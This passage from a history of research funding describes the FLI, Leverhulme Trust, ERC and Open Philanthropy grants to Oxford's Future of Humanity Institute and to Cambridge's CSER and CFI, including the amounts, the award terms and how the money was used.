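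FLI limited overheads to 15%. If that meant 15% of direct costs, a host university recovered less than half of what a research council would pay in the earlier example, but more than the Leverhulme Trust pays.

Applicants sent a summary of about a page by 1 March, and those who passed the first screening sent a full proposal by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, a panel ranked them in late June, and FLI announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after Musk's gift.

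Open Philanthropy became a funder while the competition was under way. Its programme officer Howie Lempel and Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, read the first-round applications and concluded that $6m would leave promising proposals unfunded. In about May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1m. It settled on $1,186,000 after attending the panel's final meeting.

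Open Philanthropy's contribution also eased a restriction on Musk's gift, which FLI had to spend at $2m a year for three years. If FLI gave $300,000 to a one-year project, it would have $300,000 to spare in each of the next two years, but few applicants had costs that began that late. Lempel helped redesign about ten budgets to fit the three-year pattern, and Open Philanthropy's money made it easier to fund shorter projects.

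Amodei sat on the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy thought these four would probably not have won grants without him. It also estimated that about eight of the winning projects were below the cut-off before it added its money, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving less to others.

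FLI chose 37 winners from about 300 applicants. In July 2015 it planned to award them about $7m, close to the sum of Musk's $6m and Open Philanthropy's contribution. Its later record of the programme gives $6.5m, which may be nearer to what FLI paid, because the July figures were recommendations. The "$11M" in the title of FLI's announcement is Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's money, including about $4m that FLI was holding back for later rounds.

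### The awards to Oxford and Cambridge

| Lead investigator | Institution | Purpose | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | FHI, jointly with CSER | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 |
| Owain Evans | FHI | Teaching AI systems to infer human values | $227,212 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford, Department of Computer Science | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
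| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI | Choosing between kinds of AI safety work | $119,670 |

These four awards total $1,971,882, more than a quarter of the round. The joint centre's $1.5m was the largest grant in the competition. FLI had expected to spend a fifth of the money on policy, and this grant alone came to about that much.

The centre's $1.5m award explains the press accounts of a £1m gift from Musk. It was worth about £960,000 at the July 2015 exchange rate, and the universities rounded up. The University of Oxford named only Musk in the headline of its press release, and domain-b's *Elon Musk funds Oxford, Cambridge research on safe and beneficial AI* (2015) repeated the story under a nearly identical headline. Both texts add that the grant came from FLI and that Open Philanthropy also contributed. Musk supplied about five-sixths of the money for the round,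 so the headlines were right about the main donor, but he did not choose the two institutes himself.

Sandberg writes that FHI researchers received $1.8m. The awards to Bostrom, Evans and Cotton-Barratt total $1,846,882, so he was almost certainly counting all three. FHI probably received less, because the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was a partner in the largest award. Neither university appears to have published the split. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* also lists Cotton-Barratt's grant under the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity that promotes evidence-based giving. He was its director of research and also worked at FHI (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*).

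Wooldridge's grant is not included in Sandberg's total because it went to another department. Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, worked with the philosopher Peter Millican and the ethicist Paula Boddington. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023), the three planned to draw on codes of medical ethics and test the lessons on medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated trading. They also planned to ask whether a code for AI research could reduce the risks of later research into superintelligence.

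### The joint centre

According to CSER's notice of the grant, Bostrom proposed in his application to research the long-term effects of AI, the strategic consequences of systems that surpass people in most fields, and policies that might reduce the danger. The centre began in 2016. FHI listed it among its research areas on its website, so it was probably a programme inside FHI with a Cambridge partner rather than an institution with its own premises and management.

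Its best-documented activities are two workshops. The first, at Oxford, was on the control problem, or how people could keep control of an AI system more capable than themselves. Participants also discussed AI policy and whether governments could develop advanced AI together, on the model of the International Space Station.

The second was on policies for responsible AI development. Participants looked for weaknesses in their own research agenda in one exercise and in global security in another. They also held a session with Open Philanthropy to think of projects for large donors who wanted to reduce existential risk. Open Philanthropy already funded the centre through FLI, and it soon became a much larger direct funder of FHI.

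It is hard to say whose salaries the centre's money paid. When the award was announced, FHI was recruiting computer scientists, machine-learning researchers and policy analysts. By June 2016 its staff included Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who attended two workshops in California that month. Ryan Carey of CSER also attended two in the same series. FLI lists one of Leike's papers among the programme's results, which suggests a connection with the grants but does not establish that the centre paid his salary.

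### Papers and projects

The link between a grant and its results is clearest for Evans. He was already at FHI when he won his award, and Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, gives Evans's title as FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow. FLI therefore funded someone whom FHI had already hired with help from the reinsurer Amlin.

Evans's project studied how a computer could learn what people want by watching what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best available option. Under that assumption, someone who takes a slow route to work because he does not know a faster one would seem to prefer the slow route, and someone who keeps putting off a task would seem not to care about it. Evans and his collaborator Andreas Stuhlmüller wanted algorithms that allowed for ignorance and inconsistency, so that people's mistakes would not be treated as preferences.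 They wrote papers on both problems, and Evans also produced an interactive online textbook.

Cotton-Barratt's project was about how to spend money on AI safety. Direct work on the safety of existing kinds of system is the better investment if human-level AI is close, but theory and training new researchers may do more good if it is far away, because the systems that eventually matter could be quite different. He planned to estimate the probabilities, use them to model what an extra dollar would achieve, and make recommendations to funders and policymakers.

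By June 2016 Cotton-Barratt had informal versions of the model and had decided that it also needed to distinguish futures in which one group gains a decisive advantage through AI from futures in which none does. In his talk *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (2017), he set out the main uncertainties and told the audience that he would "focus on framing, not answers". The talk may not represent the whole project, but he was then more than a year into the grant, and the numerical estimates were the harder part of what he had promised.

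FLI also lists as results of the programme a report by Bostrom on openness in AI development and *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau on AI systems that do not learn to resist interruption by their operators. Boddington published two papers on ethical codes. Including Evans's two papers, six of the 43 publications that FLI lists have lead authors in the Oxford projects.

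Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's claim of 43 peer-reviewed papers, which seems to refer to the same list. But the list includes Bostrom's FHI technical report, a working paper, and an entry from 2013, two years before the competition. It also stops in about 2016, when most of the grants had two years to run, so it understates what they eventually produced.

### What was new about the money

FHI had worked on AI safety for years before Musk's gift. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical researchers in 2011 and 2012, and it already had some dedicated money through an AI safety initiative named after Alexander Tamas. The 2015 grants introduced an open competition for this work, with outside reviewers. Open Philanthropy called them the first set of grants meant explicitly for mainstream academic research on AI safety.

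The competition offered FHI and CSER recognition that a private gift could not. The reviewers compared their proposal with those of established computer scientists, and FLI funded it alongside work by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon. Both institutes needed this recognition because they had struggled to find a home discipline. However, the panel was sympathetic to the subject by design, so its approval is weaker evidence of their standing in academia generally than a research council's would be.

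The grants were small for the work they had to support. The joint centre had $500,000 a year for two universities, assuming the award was spread over three years. Evans had about $76,000 a year. Open Philanthropy calculated that many of the three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Applicants had reason to ask for little, since FLI had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

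FLI issued each multi-year grant as a series of one-year grants because of the way it received Musk's money. Grantees complained that this made it harder to plan research and hiring, and to get their universities to approve those plans. Yearly renewals must have been especially inconvenient for FHI, whose host faculty was slow to process even small awards.

After eighteen months, Open Philanthropy thought that the competition had made AI safety more respectable among researchers, and it picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow. It was less impressed by the six grants for policy and strategy, which it doubted it would have funded directly, and it thought some of that work would have gone ahead anyway. It named none of these six projects, but the joint centre was probably among them because it was the competition's only centre for AI policy.

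That judgement is somewhat at odds with Open Philanthropy's other decisions, since it published the assessment in April 2017, a month after awarding FHI £1.6m in general support. It may have valued the institute more than this centre, or it may not have looked closely, since it said it had reviewed the policy projects only briefly and had little confidence in its view of them.

The grants began to run out in 2018. Evans won another $225,000 from FLI for 2018–2021, according to his CV (Evans 2020), for a project with Stuhlmüller on using AI to extend human reasoning. FLI also held its second AI safety competition in 2018. By then the Governance of AI Program, which had started at FHI in 2017, was working on the joint centre's subject with a larger team. The centre had helped FHI begin this work, but FHI needed bigger grants from other funders to continue it.

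### Musk's name

In 2015 both institutes had good reason to welcome the association with Musk, because a famous donor brought attention to a subject that many academics still regarded as science fiction. Oxford mentioned Musk's endorsement of *Superintelligence* in its press release, in which Bostrom said that Musk had "decided to actually do something about it".

The same association with Musk later counted against FHI, as he became far more divisive. When Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, The Guardian described Bostrom in its headline as a philosopher backed by Musk, although Musk's only known support was a share of a three-year grant that had ended long before. In his history, written the same month, Sandberg attributes the 2015 money to FLI. The damage from such headlines is hard to measure, and Oxford had already decided to close FHI by then. But the institutes had received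 about $1.5m between them, much of it from Musk, and Oxford's own headline had made it easy for journalists to treat him as FHI's patron.

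## What changed when the Leverhulme Trust gave ten years of funding?

The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity set up in 1925 under the will of the soap manufacturer William Lever. It supports research in almost any academic subject and had no special interest in human extinction or AI. It awarded £110m in 2015, according to its newsletter (Leverhulme Trust, 2016), which featured grant holders studying Raphael's drawings, the way liquid drops hit a surface, and whether absences are real. The trustees look for originality and high-quality scholarship (Leverhulme Trust, *Trustees' Annual Report*, 2020), and the trust describes supporting "risky fundamental research" as part of its mission (Leverhulme Trust, 2022). The founders of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had to persuade a funder that, unlike James Martin, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, was not already worried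 about the future.

### The competition

In December 2014 the Trust announced a competition for research centres, each to receive up to £10m over ten years. It asked for bold, "disruptive" research that drew on several disciplines and addressed a topic that mattered to contemporary societies (Leverhulme Trust, *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, 2015). The Trust does not choose the subjects. According to Research Professional News, the fourth round ran much like earlier ones and had no thematic restrictions.

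Each university could lead only one bid, so academics first had to compete within their own university. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research manager describes how his university chose its bid. He gave academics six weeks to submit three-page proposals and received ten. A panel from across the faculties then had to choose between unrelated subjects and guess which the Trust would like. The proposed centre had to be realistic but have no equivalent anywhere in the world. When he rang the Trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant, the staff were surprised that anyone needed to ask. He resented having to sift proposals for the funder, but conceded that the competition had prompted ten new collaborations.

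Four universities won funding for research centres in the first round. Dundee's centre was for forensic science, Liverpool's for the design of new materials, and Sheffield's for reducing climate change. Cambridge's was CFI, which the Trust expected to develop a new field of research on the long-term impacts of AI.

The Leverhulme Trust took a year to get from call to award, whereas the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose its winners within six months of Musk's gift. CFI did not open until October 2016. An institute that needed to pay salaries in 2015 could not have waited for this money. Private gifts had kept the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) open and paid for grant-writing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues prepared the proposal there, so those gifts probably helped to win the £10m.

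### What the Trust paid for

The Trust described the award as "up to" £10m. Price later called it a ten-year, £10m grant that provided the centre's core funding, and Ó hÉigeartaigh stressed that it was for the full ten years. The grant averaged £1m a year, compared with roughly £600,000 from CSER's first Templeton grant.

Under the terms of the Trust's 2018 round, at least £7.5m would have gone on research staff, and the universities would have had to pay for offices and administration. For a later round, the University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call* also specified a named director to lead the centre and be responsible for delivering its research.

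Inflation was another disadvantage of the ten-year term. British consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, so if the Trust paid in equal instalments, the last £1m bought less than three-quarters of what the first had bought. A donor who gives for three years at a time can raise the next grant to keep up with salaries, but may also decide not to renew.

The announcements by the Trust, Cambridge and Oxford do not include a breakdown of the money among the four universities. Nick Bostrom said in Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the funding would let the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expand its own research, so Oxford received some of it. Its share was probably modest, because Sandberg lists CFI among the AI projects that FHI took part in but not among the grants that increased FHI's income after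 *Superintelligence*.

### Ten projects

Stephen Cave ran the centre under Price as its first executive director. He was an unusual choice for a university post. After a doctorate in philosophy at Cambridge, he had spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Stephen Cave*, before returning to writing and academic work.

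They organised the research into projects, of which there were ten when Price described them for other philosophers of science. Each had an academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Most also spanned more than one university or had an outside partner. Price called the projects the "root structure" of a new community, meaning that each was supposed to bring in specialists who had not worked on the future of AI before.

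Some of the projects continued the technical work on long-term risk that FHI and FLI had supported. One was on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what people want. Others dealt with systems already in use. A program that helps a bank decide on loans may treat some groups of customers unfairly, and the unfairness is hard to detect or challenge if nobody can explain the program's decisions. CFI's researchers worked on making such systems fair and trustworthy, and on making them interpretable, so that a person can understand the reasons for a decision. Another project was on AI and democracy.

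CFI planned from the start to study the nature of intelligence, which gave philosophers and cognitive scientists a subject of their own. Henry Shevlin, who came to Cambridge in 2017 and became an associate director of CFI, works on consciousness, creativity and the cognitive abilities of AI systems.

The work on narratives examined the stories people tell about intelligent machines, in fiction and elsewhere. They can affect what the public fears and what governments prepare for. Cave co-edited two books on the subject, *AI Narratives* (2020) and *Imagining AI* (2023). The project also attracted new funding when the Cambridge Faculty of English announced a major grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for Global AI Narratives, a study of how different cultures understand AI. Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon won the grant, with Cave and Beth Singler.

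Ten projects sharing £1m a year had about £100,000 each, enough for one researcher and some expenses. CFI could therefore cover many subjects but could not build a large team on any of them with the Trust's money alone. By contrast, FHI's Governance of AI Program focused on one subject and eventually became the institute's largest team.

### Why the programme was so broad

The reviewers' comments on Cambridge's bid are not public, so their influence on the programme has to be inferred from the competition's rules and what the centre became. In two of its other schemes, the Trust told applicants that peer reviewers and Board members gave considerable weight to applicants' reasons for choosing Leverhulme. Cambridge may also have had to explain its choice, and a good answer would have been that the work crossed too many disciplines for any one research council.

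The demand for novelty probably mattered more. By 2015, according to Oxford, FHI was the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of AI surpassing people, and CSER already studied catastrophic risks from AI. A bid for a third institute on the same subject would have looked like duplication. A centre that also studied fairness, democracy and the nature of intelligence had no obvious equivalent, and with Bostrom as a partner it could present FHI as a collaborator.

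The Trust also expected a mixture of disciplines, and later became more explicit about this. In the 2021 round it hoped for bids that would "fold the social sciences and humanities authentically into the mix", according to Bournemouth University's *Leverhulme Research Centres internal expressions of interest* (2020). CFI already fitted that description in 2015, because a philosopher directed it and a humanities centre at Cambridge had helped to assemble the bid.

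But the same facts suggest that the founders would have wanted a broad centre anyway. The Trust's summary of CFI mentioned only the long-term impacts of AI, so it cannot have insisted that the centre study present harms. The 2015 announcement put the long-term safety of AI at the core of the programme and gave autonomous weapons as its example of a nearer-term problem. Fairness and interpretability became more prominent once the academics who led the projects had a say. The competition rewarded breadth, and these academics then chose the topics. Some critics later saw this as giving way to academic pressure.

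### The European grant to FHI

FHI won its own large academic award at about this time. The European Research Council, which distributes EU money for research, gave it a €2m Advanced Grant for a project on uncertainty and precaution. Advanced Grants are for established researchers and normally last up to five years. Over a full five years, the grant would have provided €400,000 a year. Its total value was about the same as that of Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI, in 2017.

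The project concerned the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious harm even without proof that it will happen. The principle is hard to apply when every option carries some risk of disaster. For example, banning a new technique in biology might prevent a laboratory accident, but the technique might have stopped a pandemic, so the principle counts against both banning and allowing it. FHI wanted a better guide for decisions when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.

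The institute had already worked on part of this problem. In 2010 Sandberg, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand had argued that when experts estimate a very small risk, the chance of a mistake in their reasoning can be larger than the risk itself. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes a risk of one in ten million. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reduce it much if the error were in the theory. Sandberg and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the safety reports on particle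 accelerators and found weaknesses in them.

The European grant therefore paid for research on a question that FHI had been asking for years. The early complaint that academic funders forced the institute into less relevant work does not apply to this award. By then FHI was better known and could ask an academic funder to support one of its central interests.

A bid could still fail, as CSER's bid to the same council had, and applicants for such grants need to be able to survive a refusal.

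### What academic money allowed and required

The Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council could have spent the money on any other subject, so their two awards gave the institutes academic standing that a wealthy supporter or FLI's sympathetic panel could not have given them. This especially helped FHI, because outside academics helped choose its staff.

The Leverhulme grant also offered researchers more job security. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a ten-year centre would let talented people have lasting careers in the field, which FHI's two- and three-year contracts had made difficult. Shevlin's nine years at Cambridge are some evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind then appointed him as a philosopher from May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*.

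In return, the grant holders had to do recognisable academic research and could not easily use the money for campaigning. The University of Manchester's *Leverhulme Research Leadership Award* describes another of the Trust's schemes, which excludes research with an explicit element of advocacy and work aimed at immediate policy initiatives. If the centres had a similar rule, CFI could use its grant to study how governments should regulate AI but needed other money to press them to do it. The Oxford Martin School, by contrast, had been willing to pay for policy outreach. The European grant was narrower than either, since it tied FHI to one research question. A private donor who trusted an institute could let it change its plans quickly.

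### As the ten years ran out

The grant's ten years ended in December 2025 if counted from its announcement, or end in October 2026 if counted from CFI's launch. The founders had hoped to add longer-lasting funding to the Trust's money. Cambridge began to reorganise well before the ten years ended.

In November 2023, the university placed CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI in a new institute for research and teaching, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*. *Institute for Technology and Humanity* described the new body as a home and an umbrella for the three centres. Cave became the institute's director, and CFI kept its name and its own leadership. All three centres later appointed teaching staff. CFI's include a postgraduate co-ordinator and an assistant professor who directs admissions.

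Teaching brings in student fees, which do not depend on winning another large grant, and gives the university a reason to keep academic posts after a research grant ends, but it also takes up researchers' time. Neither Cambridge nor the centre appears to have published accounts showing how much of the Trust's £1m a year the fees can replace.

The centre's leadership changed during the last year of the grant. University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised a one-year post, at three days a week from January 2026, running CFI while Cave helped to direct the new institute. The duties included fundraising. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, became executive director under this arrangement, according to Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cave's second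 job is enough to explain the short contract, which needn't mean that money was tight.

The advertisement named only Imperial College London and Berkeley as the centre's branches. Oxford was no longer listed, presumably because FHI, which had run the branch there, closed in April 2024. CFI was still active in July 2026, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI)*. Its recent work covers large language models, recommender systems and tools meant to explain an AI system's decisions. The researchers found that engineers mostly use these tools to correct their own models, and that the people affected by the decisions rarely see the explanations.

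There is no public sign that the Trust has renewed the grant. It still funds ten-year centres, and the University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) confirms that each can again be bold in its choice of subject. But Cambridge would have to choose CFI over every other proposal in the university, and the Trust prefers work that may establish or reshape a field, which would put a centre already ten years old at a disadvantage. Outline applications are due in June 2027, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, so even a successful bid would leave CFI without Leverhulme money for many months after the first grant ends.

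## What did Open Philanthropy pay for at Oxford?

Open Philanthropy made shorter commitments to Oxford than the Leverhulme Trust's ten-year commitment to CFI, and revised the amounts as it went. It first paid for some of Oxford's AI research through the Future of Life Institute's competition in 2015. In September 2016 it made its first direct grant to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and it later made seven more.

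Open Philanthropy describes these as grants it "recommended", because it advised on the giving and others supplied the money. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The Oxford Martin School says Good Ventures also ran Open Philanthropy until Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017.

The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to FHI and are in dollars, converted at the time of each award.

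| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | A biosecurity post for Piers Millett | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy | $12,250,810 committed |
| By October 2020 | Doctoral places | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | Programmes for early-career researchers | $3,121,861 |
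| August 2021 | A survey of economists | $30,000 |
| — | Administration and operations | $400,000 |

The eight awards total $20.4m, or $20.3m without the 2016 grant, which agrees with the EA Forum's total of over $20m by July 2022. FHI spent less than it was awarded because a large part of the 2018 money went unused.

### A biosecurity post

The 2016 grant of £88,922 allowed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to hire one person, Piers Millett. He had worked for more than a decade with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and had experience with the World Health Organization. According to FHI, he became a senior research fellow and led its biosecurity work.

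FHI had studied pandemics as one of several global catastrophic risks, but Open Philanthropy thought FHI lacked an expert on them. Open Philanthropy treated Millett's grant as the first part of the larger grant it made six months later, and gave its reasons for both together.

### Sixteen months of reserves

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £1,620,452 in unrestricted general support. FHI planned to put £1m of this into its reserves and use the other £620,452 to support new junior staff.

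According to Open Philanthropy (2017), FHI was then receiving and spending about £1m a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which arrived in large, irregular amounts. Its unrestricted reserves were about £327,000. If all other income had stopped, they would have lasted about four months:

£327,000 ÷ £1,000,000 × 12 = 3.9 months

With the extra £1m, the same calculation gives sixteen months:

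£1,327,000 ÷ £1,000,000 × 12 = 15.9 months

An institute with several funders is unlikely to lose all its income at once. If FHI had lost half its income and kept spending at the same rate, it would have needed £500,000 a year from its reserves. The old reserves would have covered that for about eight months, and the new ones for more than two and a half years.

The larger reserves let FHI take more risks in hiring. Suppose FHI wanted to hire a researcher for two years, costing £60,000 a year, and had applied for a grant to cover it. If it made a firm offer and the application failed, it would have to find the £120,000 itself. Two such failures would have reduced the old reserves to £87,000, about one month's spending. After the 2017 grant, two failures would have left nearly £1.1m. When an application succeeded, FHI could use the same reserves to back its next offer.

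The same applied to staff already at the institute. If a researcher's grant ended in June and the next began in January, FHI would need £30,000 to keep that person for the six months between them. Promising this to ten people would have committed £300,000, almost all the money FHI had before Open Philanthropy's grant. With £1.327m, it could make the promise and still have about a year's spending left.

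The Future of Humanity Institute said the new money would let it hire more flexibly, since it would depend less on "large block academic grants". This flexibility was especially useful to an institute that relied on short contracts, because a good candidate with another job offer would probably not wait several months for a funder in Brussels or London to decide.

Open Philanthropy later wrote that its 2017 grant to FHI had also helped to fund part of the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), which began that year. The original plan did not mention this use. If the grant had been restricted to junior posts and biosecurity, FHI would have needed Open Philanthropy's permission to spend it on GovAI.

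### Why Open Philanthropy chose FHI

Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy. His main reason for supporting the institute was its director, Nick Bostrom, whom he considered an unusually original thinker about AI and global catastrophic risks. He thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best strategic analysis to date of the dangers of advanced AI, and he hoped the grant would help Bostrom produce more work.

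Beckstead also admired the other researchers' breadth and philosophical skill, and thought they shared the values of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. Open Philanthropy wanted to help that movement grow, so it counted this in FHI's favour. FHI was also working on technical AI safety with Google DeepMind, which Open Philanthropy regarded as one of the leading AI developers. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a similar record on strategic questions about AI, and FHI could use the money immediately.

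Open Philanthropy published its doubts alongside these reasons. It thought FHI's junior researchers got little attention from a senior researcher, and that more guidance would help them choose or carry out projects better. It said FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. It also worried that FHI's limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology might make its work less credible and cause it to miss important points. Recent and planned hires, including Millett, made Open Philanthropy more optimistic about this last problem.

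Open Philanthropy's most serious doubt was about Bostrom's importance to FHI. He had done much of FHI's most influential work, other funders already paid for his time, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, so doubling FHI's budget might produce much less than double the useful work. Open Philanthropy added that Bostrom had deliberately chosen how to divide his attention, and that his choice was not necessarily unreasonable.

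This doubt weakens the main argument for the grant. If Bostrom's work already had funding, another £1.6m for reserves and junior staff could increase his output only indirectly, for instance by saving him time on fundraising or giving him better colleagues. The case therefore rested more on what the rest of the institute could do, and Open Philanthropy had the most reservations about that. But Open Philanthropy had few alternatives, because hardly anyone else was doing this kind of work in early 2017. The sum was also modest for a funder that wanted to see more of it.

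FHI's staff reviewed the text before Open Philanthropy published it. That may have softened the criticism, though a good deal of it survived.

Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, including whom FHI had hired, what Millett had produced, whether the reserves had been useful and whether other funders had given money. Its later notices don't answer these questions in detail. In 2020 and 2021 it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and referred readers to its earlier explanations. The 2017 text is therefore its fullest public account of why it funded FHI, although it gave FHI far more money afterwards.

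### The terms of the 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards to FHI worth up to £13,428,434 over three years, by its latest figures. The maximum was about eight times the 2017 grant and averaged nearly £4.5m a year, compared with FHI's recent spending of about £1m a year.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that Open Philanthropy had committed £6m up front and that the rest of the money depended on hiring. FHI had to find suitable people and get their posts approved before Open Philanthropy committed the rest.

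Such a condition is reasonable for a donor who expects an institute to grow quickly, because the donor can give the money to someone else if recruitment goes badly. But FHI could not hire anyone without its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. Part of the award therefore depended on a faculty that was not party to the agreement and had its own limits on how many people it could appoint.

The £6m alone would have doubled FHI's earlier budget if spread over three years. The whole donation, including the conditional part, was the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Bostrom compared humanity's technological capability to a galloping stallion and its wisdom to a foal on unsteady legs, and called the donation "a nice apple specifically for the foal".

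The money was for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy said the largest parts would pay for the Research Scholars Programme, a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, and help FHI attract and keep staff in biosecurity and GovAI. FHI said the money would cover the programme until 2021 and fully fund up to eight graduate students.

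Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's funding as generous and unrestricted. The 2017 grant was unrestricted, but the 2018 award named particular programmes and released some of its money only for new staff. He may mean that Open Philanthropy did not choose the research projects within those programmes, since he writes that FHI was free to expand its research in the ways it thought would make the most difference.

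Two of the largest parts of the award went to groups that Bostrom did not lead. Cotton-Barratt ran the Research Scholars Programme and Allan Dafoe ran GovAI. This partly addressed the earlier concern about relying on one person, since junior researchers in these groups had another senior researcher to turn to. It may also explain why Open Philanthropy was willing to give so much more only sixteen months after doubting that a larger budget would bring proportionate results. The very short public notice of the 2018 award does not explain the change.

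### Why the figures differ

Most accounts of the 2018 award, including Sandberg's history, give the £13.3m announced in October 2018. That figure closely matches an earlier version of the grant record, which Good Ventures still shows as updated in September 2019, with a maximum of £13,328,434. Open Philanthropy updated its own record again in December 2020 and January 2021, and by then the maximum had risen by exactly £100,000, to £13,428,434.

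Open Philanthropy recorded the maximum in pounds (£13.4m) and its commitments in dollars ($12,250,810). At $1.30 to the pound, the commitments come to about £9.4m, or 70% of the maximum. The exchange rate changed during the award, so the true figure could be between about £9m and £10m. On that basis, Open Philanthropy never committed roughly £4m of what it had offered.

The updates also show roughly when Open Philanthropy made its commitments. The initial £6m was worth about $7.8m at the same rate. By September 2019 the committed total was $12,066,810, so Open Philanthropy had added a little over $4m in about a year, probably as FHI recruited people. The total rose by only $184,000 between then and January 2021. FHI's expansion under the award therefore seems to have slowed sharply after 2019, and in 2020 the Faculty imposed a freeze on hiring and fundraising.

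Commitments also differ from spending, since FHI could receive money for a post and then fail to fill it. Sandberg says a large part of the grant remained unspent but gives no figure. He may be counting the £4m that Open Philanthropy never committed, money that FHI received and could not use, or both. The $20.4m total includes only the committed part of the 2018 award, so it is less than Open Philanthropy was prepared to give, though still more than FHI spent.

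### How a committee set the later amounts

Beckstead investigated the first large grants himself. For some later awards to FHI, the amounts were set by a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the applicants. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee also set the amounts of grants to other large grantees connected with effective altruism, including two totalling $7.5m to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

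Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee's votes determined the grants. Members read the materials that the organisations submitted and met to discuss them, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget between the applicants, and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy set each grant at the average of the votes.

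Suppose three committee members vote to give FHI $1m, $1m and $4m. FHI gets the average, $2m. A majority vote would give it only $1m, because two of the three wanted to give no more than that. If the committee had to agree on a figure, the member who favoured $4m would have to persuade the other two. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. It was willing to fund work that most people doubted, in the hope that a few great successes would make up for many failures.

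The procedure was simpler than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, because each member named one sum for each organisation instead of estimating the value of each additional dollar. One very enthusiastic member could raise a grant considerably, although the other members' votes limited the effect.

Open Philanthropy said it needed a committee because it had found it hard to decide how much to give each organisation as these groups grew. It had found it even harder to understand them well enough to provide the oversight it thought it owed, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also warned that individual donors sometimes assumed it had investigated these groups more deeply than it had. Other donors could easily have taken a £13.3m grant to FHI as evidence of a thorough inspection.

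Open Philanthropy used the committee to set its funding for new doctoral places at $939,263, a figure it last updated in October 2020. In May 2020 it made two grants totalling £1,298,023 to the Research Scholars Programme to hire future scholars, again following the committee's combined judgement. In 2021 the committee approved another $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes.

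Averaging let the committee members set an amount without agreeing on the reasons for it. One member may have supported doctoral places because they were cheap, and another because few other funders offered them. The notices for all three awards state that the committee's judgements set the final figure, but give no reason for its size. Open Philanthropy ended the arrangement in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its own teams.

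### Payments outside the university

The smallest award was $30,000 for a survey of economists on how likely global economic growth was to increase significantly. It was the only one of the eight awards for a single, named piece of research. Open Philanthropy otherwise paid mainly for people and the institute's general needs.

Open Philanthropy paid the $400,000 for administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supports effective altruism projects, rather than through Oxford, as it did with the research grants. It does not explain why, but it probably did so partly to avoid the faculty's slow handling of grants.

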